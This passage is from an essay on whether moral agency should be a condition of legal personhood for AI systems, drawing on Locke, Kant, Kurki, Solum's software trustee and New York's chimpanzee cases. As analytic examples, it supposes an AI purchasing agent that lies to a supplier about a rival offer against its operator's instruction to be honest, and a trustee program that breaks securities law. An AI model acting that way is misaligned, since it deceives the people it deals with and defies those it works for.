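# Moral agency as a criterion for granting AI systems legal personhood

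## What is moral agency, and does the law require it of persons?

Legal personhood is the status that allows an entity to hold rights, owe duties, or both, under a legal system. Human beings have it from birth. Companies, universities and states also have it, as does a river in New Zealand under a statute. Since the early 1990s lawyers and philosophers have argued about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could have it too. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Many have long objected that being a person means being able to answer morally for what one does, and that a machine that cannot do this should remain a thing for which somebody else answers.

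Whether the objection succeeds depends on three questions: whether the law requires persons to be morally responsible, whether AI systems are morally responsible, and whether granting personhood to systems that are not would leave no one to answer for harm. The question about existing law is the easiest to settle. Western legal systems do not make moral responsibility a general condition of personhood, but they do require something like it for certain parts of that status.

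### Agents, patients and persons

A legal person is an entity that a legal system treats as a holder of rights, duties or both. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and whom others can rightly praise or blame for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, whether or not it is a moral agent. A healthy adult is all three. A newborn is a legal person and a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. On most views, a dog is only a moral patient.

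The moral agency criterion comes in two forms. The necessary form is that an entity should be a legal person only if it is a moral agent, and the sufficient form is that every moral agent should be a legal person. Opponents of legal personhood for AI systems need only the necessary form, while someone who thinks a future AI system might have a claim to personhood needs only the sufficient form. The sufficient form also allows companies and rivers to be legal persons even if they are not moral agents.

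Jurists also disagree about the legal half of the definition. Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), sorts the traditional definitions into several families. Some jurists require rights or duties, some require both, and some require only the capacity to have them. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that the legal person simply is a set of rights and duties. Requiring both rights and duties brings legal personhood closer to agency, because a being that must bear duties has to be able to act.

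Both forms of the criterion concern what the law should do, so existing practice cannot refute them outright. In the antebellum United States, as Kurki notes, prosecutors could charge slaves with crimes and slaves could appeal their convictions, although the law treated them as property for most other purposes. Courts thus relied on slaves' capacity to answer for wrongdoing while denying them nearly everything else that goes with being a person. This was a fault in the law and is no evidence against the sufficient form. Practice still matters, because a defender of the necessary form must account for every legal person who is not a moral agent, by arguing either that the law is wrong to recognise it or that there is a reason to make an exception.

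### Locke, Kant and Gray

Personhood has long been associated with responsibility. In the chapter on identity that he added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), John Locke called "person" a "forensic" term, meaning that it is used in judging, to tie actions and the merit or blame for them to a being who can own them. He applied it only to intelligent agents capable of a law and of happiness and misery. He distinguished the person from the "man", the living human animal, because he wanted to explain whom it is just to reward or punish for a past act, and he thought this depended on consciousness, not on having the same body.

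A century later, Immanuel Kant built the connection into his definition of a person. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), a person is a subject to whom we can impute actions, and a thing is something to which we can impute nothing. To impute an action to someone is to judge that they freely caused it and so deserve credit or blame for it. If a falling roof tile kills a passer-by, we cannot impute the death to the tile, because the tile is only a link in a chain of causes.

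Neither Locke nor Kant was proposing a criterion for legal status. Locke had divine judgement in mind as well as courts, and Kant counted children as persons from birth, with a claim on their parents' care, years before they could be held responsible for their actions. But the strict division between persons and things did enter legal doctrine. Lawyers often credit it to Rome. Kurki thinks this is probably a mistake, since the Roman jurist Gaius discussed slaves under both headings, and traces the division instead to Renaissance scholars, then to Kant and Hegel, and finally to the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny. Savigny held that only human beings had the inner freedom that makes a real person, and that the law merely treats corporations as if they were persons.

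In *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909), the American lawyer John Chipman Gray defined a person, in the technical legal sense, as a subject of legal rights and duties. He also thought that exercising a right requires a will, so calling something without intelligence and will a person is a fiction in which the law attributes someone else's will to it. Lawrence Solum's 1992 essay on AI personhood discusses this passage.

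Gray's account supports the moral agency criterion less than it seems to. Gray did not think such fictions improper, and a company whose personhood is fictional must still pay its debts. Moral agency also requires more than intelligence and will, since a psychopath can have both without being able to understand why cruelty is wrong.

### Infants and severely disabled adults

Infants are the hardest case for the claim that moral agency is necessary for legal personhood. An infant can own property, inherit, be a party to a contract and sue through a representative, and killing an infant is homicide. Yet infants cannot be blamed for anything they do, and courts do not hold them responsible. Similarly, adults with the most severe mental disabilities and people in a coma remain legal persons regardless of whether they can be held responsible for their actions.

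Kurki is not convinced that the criterion can be saved by attributing duties to infants. An infant who owns a house may owe tax on it, and civil lawyers would commonly call the tax the infant's duty, but Kurki objects that no one expects the infant to do anything. Suppose a baby, Lauri, has a guardian, Maria. Maria has to manage a set of rights and duties that is in Lauri's name and should benefit Lauri. If Maria stops being the guardian, someone else takes over the duties. "Lauri's duties" is therefore shorthand for the duties of whoever is standing in for Lauri.

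The better defence is that infants belong to a kind whose members are normally moral agents. An infant will probably become one, and a comatose adult may have been one. The defence also covers human beings who never will be, because they belong to the same species. It fits the law, which grants personhood at birth without any test of ability. It also explains why infants are legal persons and dogs are not, which an appeal to moral patienthood does not explain, since both can suffer.

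But if membership of a kind is enough, the individual no longer has to be a moral agent, and the necessary form has been replaced by a different principle. That principle needs its own argument, because a status that rests on an ability does not usually extend to those who lack the ability. A blind person, for example, cannot get a driving licence on the ground that human beings can normally see. A simpler explanation of why the law protects infants is that they can be harmed and their lives matter.

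The appeal to kinds is even harder to apply to AI systems, because a model might belong to the kind "software", "language model", or one developer's product line. If the kind is broad enough, no system would ever qualify, however capable, while a narrow kind would let a broken copy of a morally competent system inherit its status.

### Companies, ships, idols and rivers

Companies raise a different difficulty, since they bear many duties. They can sue, owe debts and commit crimes. They are legal persons even though philosophers still dispute whether a company can be a moral agent in its own right. Defenders of the criterion usually reply that companies act through human beings who are moral agents, so a court can always judge the conduct of someone behind the company.

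This is right about most artificial persons. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, finds it telling that companies, religious bodies, governments and international organisations are all made up of human actors. But as a defence of the criterion, the point again substitutes a different requirement, that a legal person should have moral agents behind it. An AI system with an owner and an operator could meet that requirement as easily as a company does.

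A company does not have to be a group. Kurki gives the example of Mary, who sets up Mary Inc. to keep the debts of her veterinary practice separate from her private debts. This creates no new agent, but Mary now has two sets of rights and duties, one of which she can sell.

Admiralty law allows a claimant to proceed against a ship itself. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the brig *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other ships, even though its owners had done nothing wrong. No one thought the brig itself was morally at fault. The case illustrates the difference between accountability and desert, which people often merge when they discuss responsibility. Accountability means being answerable in practice, through compensation, sanction or correction, whether or not blame is deserved. Desert means that a wrongdoer merits punishment because of what it did, apart from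 any useful effect the punishment has. Selling a ship to pay claimants provides accountability even though the ship doesn't deserve punishment. Admiralty lawyers disagree about whether this makes the ship a person or merely a convenient defendant.

Some legal persons seem to have no agency at all. In 1925 the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for British India, accepted that a Hindu family's idol was a juristic entity and said that a disinterested representative should speak for it. New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017 describes the Whanganui River as a living whole, in keeping with Māori belief, and makes it a legal person. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and Chesterman observes that such rights can come without obligations.

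How much these cases prove is disputed. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, denies that idols and bodies of water are legal persons, even when a legislature or court has declared that they are, because they lack ultimate value and so cannot hold claim-rights, meaning rights that consist in somebody else's owing them a duty. On this analysis the statute is valid law, but it actually arranges the powers and duties of certain human beings. The legal theorist Raimo Siltala holds instead that appointing a guardian or spokesman is enough to make something a legal person. Even if Kurki is right, this does not support the moral agency criterion. Kurki's test excludes the river because nothing can be good or bad for it, and infants pass that test although they are not moral agents.

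Chesterman makes sense of this untidy collection by distinguishing instrumental reasons for granting personhood, where the grant is useful, from inherent reasons, where the entity is entitled to it. Companies are legal persons because that status encourages investment and lets an enterprise outlive its founders, whereas human beings qualify because they are human. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, keeps the distinction and adds that a grant can rest on both kinds of reason, as when a legislature makes a river a person to protect something it values for its own sake.

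The moral agency criterion fits best with inherent reasons for granting personhood. It may help determine who deserves to be a person, but it gives a legislature little reason to withhold personhood when it wants a convenient holder for a bank account. To apply the criterion there, a defender would have to argue from consequences, showing that granting personhood for convenience does harm when the recipient is not a moral agent. The existing cases do not show this on their own.

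In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) draws the broader conclusion from the same history that legal personhood has served governance and has not reflected moral agency. This seems correct for companies, trusts and rivers. It is less convincing for human beings, who are owed recognition as persons under modern human rights law.

### The chimpanzee ruling

In one modern case, a court made personhood depend on responsibility. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaigning organisation, sought a writ of habeas corpus, the traditional remedy for unlawful detention, for a captive chimpanzee called Tommy. A New York appellate court refused in December 2014, in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project v. Lavery*. The judges reasoned that the law had consistently defined legal personhood by both rights and duties, and that the two go together as part of a social contract. They concluded that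 giving chimpanzees the rights of human beings would be inappropriate because chimpanzees cannot bear legal responsibilities.

The Project complained that many of the scholars the court cited define a person as a holder of rights or duties, and Kurki adds the objection about infants. The court had anticipated that objection and answered in a footnote that human beings collectively have the ability to bear legal responsibility, even if some individuals do not. This is the appeal to kinds again, and the court offered little argument for it.

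In 2018 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear a further appeal in the litigation. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that outcome but criticised the reasoning in a separate opinion. He pointed out that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, yet no one would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for them. In 2022 the same court nonetheless refused the writ to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, by five votes to two, and the majority again cited the inability of animals to take on legal duties.

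*Lavery* is the best judicial authority for the criterion, but it does not establish that legal persons must be moral agents. The court asked whether a chimpanzee could bear legal duties. Companies bear legal duties, yet philosophers disagree about whether they are moral agents. An AI system that reliably performed contracts and paid damages might likewise pass the *Lavery* test without being an appropriate object of blame. The decision also concerned animals and one particular remedy, so it is uncertain whether it applies more broadly.

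### One status or several

The law may have more than one idea of a person, with responsibility central to only one of them. The legal theorist Ngaire Naffine argued in 2003 that lawyers use three, often switching between them without noticing. In the thinnest, which Naffine called the Cheshire Cat, a person is only a capacity to bear rights and duties, which anything could have in principle. The second equates the person with the human being, from birth until death. The third is the "responsible subject", the rational adult who makes contracts and answers in court for crimes and civil wrongs. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, uses Naffine's account to separate legal personhood from legal agency, the ability to change rights and duties by one's own acts, which a newborn lacks despite being a legal person.

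Only one of Naffine's conceptions, the responsible subject, requires anything like moral agency. This explains why the criterion can seem obvious to a criminal lawyer and baffling to a company lawyer. It also means an argument can equivocate by starting from the responsible subject, where it is natural to require agency, and ending with a conclusion about personhood in general.

Kurki's "bundle theory" goes further and treats legal personhood as a cluster of separable elements, many of which an entity can have without having all. Some are passive: protection of life and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, freedom from being owned, standing to sue, and recognition as the victim of a crime. An infant has all of these. Others are active: the power to make contracts and manage one's affairs without a representative, and liability in criminal and civil law. The passive elements require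 a being with interests that someone could harm, while the active ones require a being that can act and has some grasp of rules.

A person can acquire the active part of legal personhood gradually. Under the Finnish law on freedom of religion, parents decide the religious affiliation of a child under 12. From 12, they need the child's written consent. From 15, the child can join or leave a religious community with the parents' written consent, and an adult decides alone. It is difficult to identify a single moment in this sequence when someone becomes a person by becoming responsible.

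According to Kurki's earlier chapter, only an AI system with ultimate value could be a purely passive legal person, as an infant is. A system without such value could be a legal person only by bearing duties or exercising legal powers, and even this would require less than moral agency. Trading partners need to be able to rely on the system to adjust its behaviour once it has signed a contract, whether or not it experiences anything in doing so. Kurki allows that moral agreements may require more than legal contracts do.

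Critics of the cluster theory fairly object that under it, a judge has more trouble telling who is a person than under a definition based on rights and duties. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel has proposed defining a legal person as a holder of fundamental rights instead. The choice between these theories makes little difference to the moral agency criterion, because infants have fundamental rights too.

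### What American courts look for

Theories of personhood can differ greatly from what judges write, and an empirical study of American case law set out to measure the difference. A search using terms such as "legal person" and "juridical entity" found 53 decisions since 1809 on whether an artificial entity was a legal person, excluding disputes about foetuses. Ten came from the US Supreme Court, 22 from lower federal courts and 21 from state courts. The study coded the grounds that judges relied on in their passages on personhood into 32 conditions and counted how often each appeared.

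Courts most often looked to statute, considering in 47% of the cases whether legislation made the entity a person. In 15%, judges read a grant of personhood into a statute that did not mention the entity. (A case could count under several headings.) The ability to sue and be sued was a condition in 40%. Autonomy, which scholars of AI personhood discuss at length, appeared in 2%, and intelligence and awareness hardly appeared at all. The ability to be held legally accountable was one of the 32 conditions, but not a leading one at any level of court.

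The study also found that much of the reasoning is circular. Judges cited an entity's ability to sue as a ground for finding that it was a person, although that ability is normally a consequence of legal personhood. The study concludes that the case law does not support personhood for AI systems and that legislators should hesitate before creating it. Part of the reason is that some courts, especially state courts, looked for an aggregate of individual human beings, which an AI system is not.

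These figures show that American judges have granted or refused personhood to artificial entities for two centuries with almost no inquiry into whether the entity could think or choose. They do not show what judges believe about human persons, whom the search left out. The sample is also small, with 53 cases divided among five levels of court, so some percentages rest on two or three decisions. Judges may have rarely discussed autonomy because nearly every entity in the sample was a company, an association or a public body run by people, which gave them little reason to ask whether the entity could make its own decisions.

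## How did Lawrence Solum connect responsibility with legal personhood in 1992?

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the American law professor Lawrence Solum (1992) imagined two cases in which an artificial person would make its own decisions. In one, a computer program administers a trust, and in the other, an AI sues for constitutional rights. Solum was mainly interested in whether artificial intelligence is possible at all, and hoped that legal cases would make that debate more concrete, since a court needs to know what practical difference an answer makes. But both cases also raise the question of whether a legal person must be capable of responsibility, because a trustee has to answer for mistakes and citizens have duties as well as rights.

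### The software trustee

In a trust, a person called the settlor gives property to a trustee, who must manage it for a beneficiary. Solum imagined software taking over the trustee's work in three stages. At first, the program buys and sells shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final investment decisions and checks that the program is following the terms of the trust. Then programs become better investors than people, and settlors instruct their trustees to follow the software's advice. The trustee now signs papers for thousands of trusts and does little else, apart from handling the occasional lawsuit. Finally, a settlor names the program itself as trustee, perhaps to save the human trustee's fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle.

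American trust law already allowed governments and corporations to be trustees, so a trustee did not have to be human. But Solum did not think this settled the matter, because governments and corporations have human officers. He considered two objections to appointing the program as trustee: that it could not take responsibility for a breach of trust, and that it could not exercise judgement.

### Compensation and punishment

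A trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss. A program with no assets cannot pay, but Solum pointed out that it could carry insurance, possibly at a lower premium than a human trustee would pay. Liability for negligence exists mainly to compensate the victim, and the insurance would do that.

Theft by a program acting as trustee is a harder problem, because insurers may not cover intentional wrongdoing and no one can send a program to prison. The state can punish every kind of person who may currently act as a trustee, so its inability to punish the program might be a reason to disqualify it. Solum thought the strength of this objection depends on the purpose of punishment.

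If the purpose of punishment is deterrence, the objection fails, because the program Solum had in mind was incapable of stealing. This would be a reason to prefer it to a human being. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, it is hard to see how trust-administration software could deserve anything. Solum suggested that this theory might still clearly imply that the program deserves no punishment, because it lacks whatever makes moral persons deserving. On a third theory, punishment educates the public, in this case by showing that trusteeship carries serious responsibilities. Solum doubted that anyone would learn this from the punishment of a program, and was not sure what would count as punishing one, though turning it off might.

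The reply about desert covers what a court should do with a program that has gone wrong, but not whether to appoint the program in the first place. Someone who believes a trustee must be capable of guilt will take "it deserves no punishment" as a concession. Solum seems to have seen this. He called the difficulty a "deep problem" because our understanding of human competence is connected to our views about responsibility and desert. This is the closest he comes in the essay to endorsing the moral agency criterion.

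Solum then observed that corporations raise the same problem. Courts convict them of crimes, although it is far from certain that a corporation can deserve punishment. The penalty falls on the owners, and an AI system's owners might feel its punishment in a similar way. Solum added in a footnote that under the traditional common law, a trustee who took trust property could not be guilty of larceny because the trustee held legal title. Liability to criminal punishment was therefore not always a condition of being a trustee.

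In another footnote, Solum questioned whether a program could have duties at all. On one view of morality, duties exist only where there is temptation, so we have a duty not to steal because we are sometimes tempted to. A program that could not be tempted would then have no moral duties, and imposing legal duties on it would separate legal duty from moral duty. Solum wondered whether it would be better to create a new legal category for systems that have human-like abilities but lack parts of human moral psychology. He did not commit himself to this view of morality, which would also imply that God has no moral duties, a conclusion many believers would reject.

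### Bonds, beneficiaries and lawsuits

Solum illustrated the judgement objection with three problems that a trustee might face. In the first, taken from a standard summary of American trust law, a will directs a trustee to invest in bonds of the Imperial Russian government, but a revolution follows and the new rulers repudiate the bonds. A court will order the trustee not to buy them. Solum could easily imagine a program that kept buying them because the price was low. The settlor could provide for a human to take over when circumstances change, but the program would still have to detect the change. To manage without a human, it would need a solution to what AI researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which facts matter in a new situation.

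The second problem is fairness. Suppose one beneficiary receives the income from a trust for life and another inherits the capital afterwards. If the first unexpectedly needs more money, the trustee may be able to provide it only by accepting slower growth in the capital. Trustees have a duty of impartiality, and Solum thought that fulfilling it requires a sense of fairness.

The third is litigation, where a trustee sued by a beneficiary has to decide whether to settle and notice when the lawyers are wasting the trust's money. Solum warned against romanticising human trustees, who often make bad decisions about lawsuits. The trust could also appoint a human substitute for the case, or authorise the program to rely on its lawyers' advice.

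Solum rejected the objection that the human substitute in such an arrangement is the real trustee. If a settlor appoints a friend, with a lawyer to take over if there is trouble, and no trouble comes, we would say that the friend was the trustee. This matters for the claim that every artificial person needs a moral agent behind it, because a human who could have stepped in but never did has not made any of the decisions.

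Solum found no legal category of limited-purpose trustee. Anyone who may administer a simple trust may also administer the most complicated one, so a program would have to be competent to administer any trust. Solum measured this competence with the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Solum argued that an AI that passed would be more than competent enough, because the questioner could ask it about the Russian bonds.

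### An AI that claims constitutional rights

The second thought experiment takes place in a more distant future, in which AIs manage factories and write best-selling novels. One of them sues its owner, arguing that the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery, forbids anyone to own it. Solum asked whether an AI should have rights for its own sake, setting aside whether giving it rights would be useful to people. One group of objections is that an AI would lack something essential to a person, such as consciousness, feelings, a soul, intentionality or free will. The last two bear directly on moral agency.

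Intentionality, in the philosophical sense, is the quality of being about something. The philosopher John Searle had argued that computer programs lack it. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese locked in a room, answering Chinese messages by looking up the characters' shapes in an English rule book. The people outside think the person inside understands Chinese, but that person understands none of it.

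Solum noted that criminal law depends on intentionality, because courts consider what a defendant intended, believed and knew. This suggests an argument that if AIs cannot commit crimes or owe duties, they cannot do their part, so it would be unfair of them to ask for rights. Solum replied that infants and insane adults have some constitutional rights without the usual liabilities, and that courts might sentence AIs that do wrong to "reprogramming".

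Neither reply is conclusive. Solum conceded in a footnote that we may give rights to infants only because they are human. This is the appeal to kinds again, with humanity as the requirement instead of intentionality. Reprogramming provides accountability because it corrects the system, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that rights belong to those who can recognise a duty and choose to honour it.

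On free will, Solum accepted that there would be no good reason to treat AIs as persons if they only carried out instructions mechanically, but he expected the serious candidates to deliberate and plan. He did not count it against AIs that physical causes produce everything they do, because physical causes produce human actions too. He thought the most plausible view is that an action is free if it results from conscious reasoning and deliberation, as an AI's actions might. He also imagined a controller with a red button marked "Obey" that could override an AI's will. If someone could implant such a device in a human brain, the victims would lose an important capacity, and we would not usually hold them liable for what it made them do, but we would still regard everyone else as a person. These replies are good, but because Solum's account requires conscious reasoning, an AI has free will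 in his sense only if the objection about consciousness can also be answered.

Solum expected judges and juries deciding whether an AI really had such qualities to have little patience with the Chinese room argument. They would doubt the AI at first, but the doubt might fade if they dealt every day with systems that it was practical to treat as understanding and intending things. *Tool or Colleague?*, a later critique of AI personhood, objects that the usefulness of treating a system as if it had a mind is poor evidence that it has one. It points out that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, from whom Solum took the idea, recommended treating a chess computer as if it had beliefs because this helps to predict its moves.

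The criticism has force, but Solum partly anticipated it. He noted that we treat cats as having intentions without giving them constitutional rights. He also accepted that behaviour is only evidence of consciousness, which scientists could overturn by showing that a particular AI produced the outward signs without the underlying processes. In his view, everyday experience would settle the dispute only while no better evidence was available.

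### What Solum did and did not conclude

Solum thought that the general question of whether AI systems should be legal persons could not be answered until daily life with AI made it urgent. He also did not conclude that only moral agents should be legal persons. He held that an AI's eligibility to serve as a trustee should depend on whether it can do the job, and that whether it has an inner mental life "is simply not a useful question" in that case. For constitutional rights, he held that competence is relevant but insufficient, and that facts about the AI's mind matter.

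Solum also denied that either legal personhood or moral rights entail the other. Corporations have a constitutional right to free speech, but it does not follow that they have a moral right to it. Nor does having a moral right automatically mean that there should be a legal one. The same considerations may be relevant to both, so one can still argue that legal personhood should require moral agency, but this requirement does not follow from the definition of a legal person.

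The second experiment supports the criterion less than its list of objections might suggest. For Solum, the key question about consciousness is whether an AI could experience its own life as good or bad. That question concerns moral patients, and a being might have such experiences without being capable of responsibility. At the end of the essay, Solum says that judges who can find no common ground should respect the rights of those who "mutually recognize one another as fellow citizens". This hints at support for the criterion, since mutual recognition sounds like something only agents can do, but he does not develop the point.

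### Competence in 2026

AI systems have now passed the Turing test. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released their study in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then had to pick out the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a character to play, and 36% of the time without one. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that interrogators still chose GPT-5, playing a character, 59% of the time after 15-minute conversations.

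This is weaker evidence of a competent trustee than Solum would have expected, because he assumed the questioner would set hard problems. Most of these interrogators made small talk, and they tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Solum never proposed it as the legal test for constitutional rights, which he thought were too serious to be decided by a parlour game.

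The three trustee problems are a better guide. A current language model can explain why a trustee should stop buying the bonds of an overthrown government, set out the competing claims of two beneficiaries, or make the case for settling a lawsuit. This is a large change from 1992, when Solum thought AI would not soon be able to cope with complex novelty. But explaining these problems is still some way from administering a trust for decades, which would require the system to notice the overthrow without being asked about it.

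Brown, in *AI and trusteeship*, argues from English trust law that AI should never do more than assist a trustee, and uses examples very close to Solum's. Brown holds that treating beneficiaries fairly and choosing between litigation and compromise both require human judgement. In one case, a beneficiary asked for just over half the shares in a hotel company. The court ordered a sale instead, because a controlling stake would have been worth more than that beneficiary's fair portion. Brown considers such reasoning beyond current AI, which seems doubtful because the point about controlling stakes is familiar. The argument about accountability is stronger. Trustees are personally accountable for their decisions, and the law assumes that anyone they delegate to is a legal person. But that is the present law, and Solum was asking whether to change it.

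Some products are at Solum's first stage. TechIntelPro's *ProTrustee launches AI platform for trust administration* describes a system in which a human must review every recommendation. The third stage also has advocates. In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, Murphy (2025) discusses a trustee program trained on the settlor's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. American law seems to rule this out, so Murphy suggests appointing a company whose human manager must follow the program's directions.

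It is uncertain how well such a program would represent the settlor. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chat system from ten years of one person's messages. Friends and colleagues who talked to both the system and the person identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, too small a sample to distinguish the result from guessing. But it is easier to sound like someone than to make the decisions they would make. The same paper cites 19 studies in which the responses of "digital twins", built from people's survey answers, correlated only weakly (0.20) with those people's own responses.

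### A trustee that could steal

Making an AI trustee more competent weakens the objection that it lacks judgement but strengthens the objection that it can't be held responsible. Solum could dismiss concerns about deterrence because his program was too limited to steal. But he also wanted a trustee that could handle novel situations, fairness and litigation, and a system with those abilities could probably work out how to embezzle. He partly concedes this in a footnote, where he imagines a trustee program that obtains inside information from other AIs and breaks securities law on its own initiative.

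*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds a gap in responsibility when an AI agent masterminds a crime, because the agent lacks the legal personhood and intent that a conviction requires. It mentions a proposal to deter AI agents with a separate system of penalties outside criminal law. Critics object that penalties work on people through fear and pain. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that penalties can deter any agent whose behaviour is goal-directed, whether or not it feels anything when they frustrate its goals. This is plausible, but it depends on how a given system responds, and an operator can often change the system directly. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, which repeated Solum's thought experiments in 2016, lists the options as modifying the program, isolating it from the network and deleting it without a backup.

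*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) summarises an argument by the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, who accept that punishing an AI could discourage others from developing similar products and could express condemnation. This partly answers Solum's doubt about the educational effect of punishment. Abbott and Sarch still think the drawbacks are too great, and would rather designate a human to face liability for the system's crimes. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks (2026) similarly places a trustee-like duty of loyalty on whoever deploys the system.

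All of these proposals aim at deterrence, correction or compensation. A system could respond to every penalty and run a trust better than any human without deserving blame. Whether it could deserve blame depends on whether it understands what it is doing and acts for its own reasons, which Solum's tests of competence do not establish.

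## Could an AI system be a moral agent?

Philosophers disagree about what a machine would need to be a moral agent, meaning something that others could rightly praise or blame. Some look only at how a system behaves and what it causes. Others insist that it must be conscious, which nobody knows how to test. A third group takes a middle position, requiring an ability to make moral judgements and act on them, which they think a system might have without feeling anything.

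Suppose a hospital instructs an AI agent to buy surgical gloves at a good price and to deal honestly. The agent tells a supplier that a competitor has offered the same gloves for 10% less, although the agent's own records show that there is no such offer. The supplier lowers its price. We would blame a human buyer who did this, but theories of moral agency disagree about whether we could blame the AI agent.

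### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders gave the most permissive account of moral agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They required a system to be interactive, so that it and its surroundings affect each other; autonomous, so that it can change its own state without an outside trigger; and adaptable, so that experience can change the rules it follows. Such a system is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no beliefs, intentions or feelings.

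Their best argument is that we often have to identify and stop the source of a harm without knowing what is going on inside it. They compared artificial agents with search-and-rescue dogs, which do good by finding people even though no one thinks they are morally responsible. They therefore separated accountability from responsibility. The purchasing agent is accountable because the false statement came from it, so its operator should correct, restrict or delete it. But responsibility depends on mental states that the agent may not have, so this account gives us no grounds for blaming it.

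The philosopher Deborah Johnson objected in 2006 that computer systems are never independent of the intentions of the people who design and use them. Her objection is more convincing for a spreadsheet than for an AI agent that deceives a supplier after its operator told it to be honest. A bigger difficulty with calling AI systems moral agents is that a system can cause harm without doing wrong. If the capacity to cause good or harm were enough for legal personhood, the test would also be far too broad, since rescue dogs and much trading software would pass it.

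### Does blame require feeling?

Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), held that a moral agent must choose freely and know right from wrong, and that both abilities presuppose consciousness. He also argued that praise and punishment are rational responses only to something that can feel states such as pride and shame, so it makes no sense to blame an unconscious machine, however sophisticated. This argument is about whether the machine deserves praise or blame, and its developer could still have good reasons to retrain it.

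Carissa Véliz reached a similar conclusion in *Moral Zombies* (2021) by considering the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that is just like a person but has no experiences. She argued that it could not understand morality, because understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain. In her view, an algorithm's "values" are entries on a list with numbers attached, and because nothing matters to the algorithm, it cannot act for moral reasons.

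On both views, we cannot blame the purchasing agent unless it is conscious. Without consciousness, it might explain well why fraud is wrong, but it would not know what it is like to be cheated.

One reply is that people born unable to feel physical pain still know that it is wrong to break someone's arm. Véliz could answer that they have suffered in other ways and can extrapolate, so the example shows at most that no particular feeling is necessary. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) offer a better reply in *Artificial Persons*, where they distinguish between acting from a principle and merely complying with it. An honest trader, unlike an opportunist, would still tell the truth when lying was more profitable. They think this reliability across circumstances is what matters, and a system could have it without feeling anything. They also point out that, as Kant conceded, we can never be certain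 of our own motives, so it would be unfair to demand proof of a machine's.

But reliability alone seems too weak. The mechanisms they think could supply it include software that monitors an agent's proposed actions and blocks the bad ones. If such a filter stopped the purchasing agent from sending any false statement, the agent's dealings would be reliably honest, but it is hard to see why the agent would deserve credit.

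### Companies as a model

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from organisations such as companies, which can pursue goals of their own and sometimes cause harm that we cannot fully trace to their members' faults. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the law held no one responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap, and List expects AI systems to create more of them. But he does not think that a gap justifies blaming whatever caused the harm. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which humans bear little responsibility, and that does not make the hurricane responsible.

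List therefore sets conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The entity must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. It must also have the information needed to judge, and control over what it does. The purchasing agent had the information, since its records showed no rival offer, and presumably it could have negotiated truthfully. So we can blame it if it could recognise that the deception was wrong and act on that. List does not require it to be conscious, though he thinks consciousness is necessary for having rights for one's own sake. A system could therefore be a moral agent without being a moral patient, while the opposite is true of a newborn.

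One objection is that companies respond to moral arguments only because the people in them do, and an AI system has no people in it. List replies that what matters is whether others can reason with the entity as a whole, and that different mechanisms could make this possible. This is a fair defence of the possibility, but it gives up much of the analogy's support for it. Companies show that an entity can respond to moral reasons when moral agents make its decisions, which tells us little about whether software can.

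In 2019, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä raised a different problem, arguing that even a robot with all the right capacities would not be autonomous, because other people engineered its values. They likened it to a person who has been brainwashed, whom we excuse. List compares AI designers to parents, who shape their children but do not normally answer for what those children do as adults. The comparison is imperfect, because parents cannot specify the character they want, test the result and retrain the child. Still, we usually blame adults who act on bad values from their upbringing, so having engineered values cannot be a complete excuse unless we can explain why it differs from having values instilled by a bad upbringing.

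Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, applies similar conditions and concludes that artificial agents that meet them should have rights like those of companies. Laukyte accepts interpreting a system as if it had beliefs and desires, while List treats success in interpreting it this way only as evidence that it is an agent. List's version is the safer basis for blame, because it would be a mistake to blame something that only appeared to understand what it was doing.

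### Possible in principle, but not yet

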